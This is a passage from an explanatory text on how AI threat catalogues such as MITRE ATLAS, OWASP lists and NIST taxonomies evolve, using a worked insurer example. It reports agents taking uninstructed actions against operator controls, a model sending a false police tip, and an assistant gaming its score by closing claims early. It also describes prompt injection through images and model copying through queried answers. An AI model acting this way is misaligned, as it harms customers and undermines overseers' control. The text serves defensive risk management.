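Anyone can propose a case study for ATLAS. According to the project documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the website checks that the file follows a published format. This check catches only formatting errors, so MITRE still has to judge the content.

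Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, describes how one entry was added. Researchers had documented SesameOp, a backdoor that received its commands through an OpenAI interface so that they looked like ordinary use of an AI service. Zenity contributed to a case study of SesameOp, and the case study inspired the new entry, a technique in which attackers misuse AI services this way. The same update added "AI Agent Clickbait", in which a web page lures an agent into harmful clicks, but Zenity gives only a hypothetical example of it. A security company benefits when the threats it protects against appear on a public list, so readers need to know how much evidence supports each entry.

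Since September 2025, ATLAS has given each technique a maturity label. A *feasible* technique has worked in a research setting, a *demonstrated* one has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and an attacker has used a *realised* one in a real incident. The labels measure evidence, so a "feasible" technique could be more harmful than a "realised" one. They also distinguish real incidents from exercises, which people commonly confuse when describing ATLAS. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, for example, describes the case studies as real attacks, although one of the examples it gives is an exercise that Microsoft's red team ran against Microsoft.

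ATLAS had 30 techniques in October 2021 (MITRE, 2021). It gained 36 in the next four years and another 35 in the eight months after that. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with 16 companies helped add or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them for agents. Much of the growth may therefore come from more people looking for techniques, since attackers probably didn't become that much more inventive.

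MITRE can also respond to events between releases. In February 2026 it published a rapid investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts on its users' systems without constant supervision. The investigators started from incidents that the security community had reported and matched each step to ATLAS (MITRE, *OpenClaw Investigation*). They then drew the sequence of steps and looked for "chokepoints", techniques that attackers rely on (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). A chokepoint is a good place for a guardrail because blocking it can stop several attacks at once. But the method can find chokepoints only in reported incidents.

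The OWASP AI Exchange is a website whose editors update it through a public repository, and other people can suggest changes. It has no editions, so a threat can appear soon after the editors agree on it, but the page a team used in March may read differently in June. The team should save a copy of the page with its threat model.

NIST updates its taxonomy much more slowly. The first draft appeared in October 2019. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023) replaced it and was open for comment for almost seven months. The final version came out in 2024 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), and another edition followed in March 2025. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft of the successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), with less than six weeks for comments. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and has a new index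 for them. It draws on a literature review, conversations with experts and original research. A threat discovered after the final version is published may not be added for more than a year.

ISO/IEC 27090 will give international guidance on AI security, and the draft European standard prEN 18282 will support the EU's AI Act. Once a standard is final, ISO normally reviews it only every five years. The OWASP AI Exchange has contributed 70 pages to each standard, and its founder works on both ISO and European standards. If the Exchange and both standards include the same threat, that is weaker evidence of its importance than agreement among three independent sources, because some of the same people may have added it to each.

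### Model theft loses its heading

OWASP's list of threats to language models has only ten entries, so adding one means dropping or merging another. The last entry in the 2023 list was "Model Theft", which covered both breaking in to copy a model and using its answers to build an imitation. The 2025 edition, published in November 2024, dropped that heading and moved imitation into "Unbounded Consumption", together with attacks that overload a service or run up its owner's bill.

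According to the American agencies' advisory on distillation, DeepSeek was collecting Claude's and other models' answers from late 2024, so the heading on model copying disappeared just as these campaigns were starting. Anyone who read only the ten headings would no longer have learned that models could be copied.

The merger made some sense, because limits on use help against all the threats under the new heading and most developers who build on a rented model have no weights of their own to lose. But the word "consumption" could lead readers to look for accounts that use too much, and in several of the campaigns the average account would have stayed well within the insurer's daily limit. The heading suits theft by break-in even less, since a thief can copy the weights file without using the model.

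The change probably did little to help the distillers. Large developers knew about model copying long before 2024 and have security teams that don't depend on a top-ten list. The threat also remained in ATLAS, whose case studies include the Microsoft exercise. In that exercise, the red team queried a model that allocated cloud resources until the team could build a working copy. They then found inputs that the copy handled wrongly and used them to make the original approve requests it should have refused. The change mattered more for a company like the insurer, which might have treated the ten headings as its whole threat list.

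### Where reward hacking appears

ATLAS catalogues what adversaries do, so reward hacking doesn't fit. Researchers have shown many times that models game their graders, which would be enough for ATLAS's "feasible" maturity label, but reward hacking could never be labelled "realised", because that label requires an attacker.

The OWASP AI Exchange leaves out reward hacking for the same reason, and the two standards may well do so too. OWASP's 2023 and 2025 lists for language models have no heading for reward hacking. The closest is "Excessive Agency", which covers the damage a model can do with too many tools or permissions, whatever the cause. OWASP's separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from December 2025, mentions reward hacking as an example under "Rogue Agents".

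NIST's 2025 taxonomy leaves out failures that occur without an adversary, but NIST has started to treat them as a security matter elsewhere. In January 2026, its *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* asked for evidence about models that harm security without any hostile input, for example through "specification gaming", which is close to reward hacking.

In October, NIST and two other American agencies published a guide to incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents. It introduces the term **control incident** (officially "SI control incident", because the US government now calls AI "super intelligence"). As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, this is an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's controls or policies, including implicit policies. An event that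 could easily have become a control incident counts as a near-miss.

The break-in at Hugging Face fits this definition well. The insurer's assistant closing claims early fits less well, because each closure is a small, permitted action. The guide is also mainly for companies that train and test far more powerful agents.

The definition excludes anything an attacker caused through prompt injection or a backdoor. This exclusion is sensible for analysis but hard to apply on the day of an incident. If the assistant emails a customer's file to a stranger, the insurer may not know for weeks whether hidden text caused the action. The insurer should record the action first and determine the cause later.

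### Where the evidence comes from

Vulnerability reports provide some of the best-documented cases, but they can be slow to appear. The public entry for EchoLeak appeared five months after researchers found the flaw. The delay protected customers but left other companies with similar assistants without a warning. Vulnerability catalogues suit flaws that a manufacturer can fix in a particular product, but they have no obvious place for a model that has memorised a letter or learned to close cases early.

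Public incident databases can include such cases, but they depend heavily on press reports, so they are likely to miss a leak that no journalist hears about.

AI developers can see attacks that nobody else can. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) describes how Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity and matched their behaviour to ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Counting an attacker's techniques is a traditional way to judge how dangerous they are, but it no longer works very well, because the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic also concluded that ATT&CK doesn't fully capture what makes attackers with AI dangerous.

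These people mostly used AI to attack other systems, so the study is more relevant to ATT&CK than to the insurer's five threats. It also leaves out banned accounts with too little detail and anyone Anthropic failed to catch. Four months later, ATT&CK's October release added techniques that involve AI. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records the additions but doesn't attribute them to Anthropic's findings.

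Companies share some information with each other and with governments, much of it voluntarily. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October guide calls for developers to meet their existing legal duties and also to voluntarily report details of control incidents and near-misses to two government centres. Companies that do so may have to answer questions from customers, journalists and lawyers that competitors avoid by not reporting.

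The number of unreported incidents is hard to estimate. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company writes that four leading developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, but he puts the true number at over 80. He gives no breakdown, and part of the gap may be because he counted events separately that a developer had grouped as one case. His company would also benefit from more concern about agents.

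His examples of delay are more specific. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, and nobody noticed for 72 days. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach. Monthly releases of a threat list can't make up for delays like these.

Sometimes a company doesn't report an incident because it never detected it. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, participants said that ordinary network monitoring may miss prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents. Investigators can also struggle to reproduce an incident, because an AI system may behave differently the second time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants also wanted contracts to specify when suppliers must notify customers. The insurer should ask for such a clause in its contract with any company that hosts a model for it, and should require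 partners to report leaked keys.

Reward hacking is especially likely to go unreported because it looks like ordinary bad service. A customer whose claim the assistant closed wrongly will complain to the claims department, if at all, and the security team may never hear about it. NIST is considering a separate part of its incident guidance on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Meanwhile, the insurer can send every upheld complaint about a closed claim to whoever maintains the reward-hacking entries.

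### When to reopen an entry

A company's own list needs a rule for each kind of change. The insurer's might look like this:

| Event | Entries to reopen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new base model, or new fine-tuning | Letter extraction, membership inference, reward hacking, copying, theft of the adapter | The weights are different, and so is much of what the assistant does |
| A new system prompt | Planted invoices, early closures | Earlier results may not hold for the new instructions |
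| A new tool or permitted destination | Planted invoices, tampering with the grader | Data may have a new way out, and the assistant a new way to raise its score |
| A new source of data | Access to other firms' files, planted invoices | The documents have their own permissions and may contain an attacker's text |
| A new supplier | Every entry with a guardrail on the supplier's side | The insurer can't assume that the new supplier has the same protections |
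| An incident or near-miss | The entry concerned, and any other that relies on the same guardrail | A guardrail that failed once may fail elsewhere |
| A newly published attack | Any entry with a similar route | The old tests didn't include it |

Old tests still count for something after a change, but much less than one might expect. Let $p$ be the probability that the old system had a serious weakness despite passing its tests, and $h$ the probability that the change opened a new one. The probability that the new system is weak is then

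$$p' = p + (1-p)h.$$

$p'$ can't fall below $h$, however many tests the old system passed. In the earlier example, the odds that the assistant was weak had fallen to 1 to 729 after three testing campaigns found nothing. If an upgrade has a 5% chance of opening a hole, the odds rise to about 1 to 18.5, well above the insurer's limit of 1 to 100. One more campaign that finds nothing would bring them down to about 1 to 166, so the insurer doesn't have to repeat all three. With a 20% chance of a new hole, it would need two such campaigns.

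The insurer starts with a guess for $h$ and can improve it by recording how many of its past changes caused a test to fail. Old test results also become less reliable over time, even if the insurer changes nothing. If there is a 1% chance each month that somebody publishes an attack that defeats a guardrail, the chance over a year is $1 - 0.99^{12}$, or about 11%. This is a good reason for every acceptance of risk to expire after a year.

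### A review after a model upgrade

Suppose the insurer moves its assistant to a newer version of the open model, keeping the same claim letters, system prompt and tools. It plans to treat the change as routine, but the new model can read images, which the old one couldn't. An attacker can now hide instructions in customers' photographs of damage.

The review might produce these invented results:

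| Entry | What the upgrade changed | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter extraction | New weights | The test flags 14 letters; a reviewer confirms no leaks | Pass |
| Membership inference | New weights, but the same private training procedure | The attack identifies 0.7% of customers; the limit is 1% | Pass |
| Planted invoices | Photographs can now carry instructions | No data leaves, but hidden text raises 9 of 100 repair estimates | Add the route; a clerk checks every estimate based on a photograph |
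| Early closures | A more capable model, trained on the same score | 13 of 300 closures are wrong; the limit is 6 | Fail |
| Copying through answers | The open model now settles 70% of test claims by itself, and the assistant 79% | Fine-tuning adds 9 points, where it used to add 20 | Keep the limits; the rival has less to gain |
| Theft of the adapter | A second adapter file now exists | The old file is still on two backups | Delete it; the old open model is still available to a thief |
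| Stolen access key; phone model | Nothing | – | No new test |

The membership result needs less testing than the others because differential privacy is a property of the training procedure. The guarantee carries over to a new base model as long as the insurer runs the procedure correctly and nobody trained that base model on the letters.

The failed test should stop the release, even though the new assistant settles more claims properly than the old one. Clerks who read the 13 wrong closures find that the new model writes more persuasive letters, so customers accept unjustified refusals more often. The insurer keeps the old version in service while it corrects the score and retrains the model. The next test should use 300 new closures, because the first 300 have influenced the training.

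The reviewer also notes which release of ATLAS she used. ATLAS has recently added about four techniques a month, so she can read every addition in an afternoon, and most won't apply to an insurer.

### Should a list change every month?

Frequent revision causes problems for everyone who builds on a list. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) points out that companies map their security controls to a particular version of ATT&CK, which changes twice a year, so the mappings go out of date. A list that changes monthly makes this worse. Revisions can also be mistaken. ATT&CK's October 2026 release restored a technique for mobile phones that had last appeared in version 11, nine versions earlier.

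However, errors stay longer in a document that is rarely revised. In June 2025, NIST noted an error in the March 2025 edition of its taxonomy but left the correction for a future revision.

Auditors and legislators have good reasons to prefer stable threat lists. A company can't show that it met a requirement if the requirement has changed since the audit, and a legislature that referred to "the current ATLAS" would let MITRE and its contributors change the law every month. A European standard can give a company a legal presumption that it complies with the AI Act, so companies should know exactly what the standard contains.

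A law can avoid most of this conflict by specifying a procedure instead of a list of threats. It could require a company to compare its threat model with a recent release of a threat list every three months, record which release it used, and give a reason for each new technique it dismisses. An auditor can check all of that years later. Dated releases with a list of changes, which ATT&CK already publishes, make this much easier than a continuously edited website. A company could still dismiss every new technique with a stock phrase, so the auditor would have to read some of the reasons.

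A similar disagreement concerns whether lists should include attacks that nobody has yet used. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as grounded in real-world observations, which keeps people from spending money on threats that exist only in laboratories. This standard seems too strict for AI systems. Researchers used models' answers to copy them in 2016, years before the large campaigns, and a list limited to attacks seen in the real world would have given developers little reason to prepare. A "realised" label also depends on someone noticing and reporting the attack, so hard-to-detect attacks such as membership inference may never receive one, however common they become.

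It is therefore better to include feasible attacks with a label, as long as teams don't rank threats by the label. The insurer can reasonably wait for a demonstration before buying an expensive guardrail against a harm it could reverse, such as an inflated repair estimate. It shouldn't wait if the harm is permanent. Nobody can make a claimant's leaked medical history secret again, so a feasible attack on the letters is reason enough to act.
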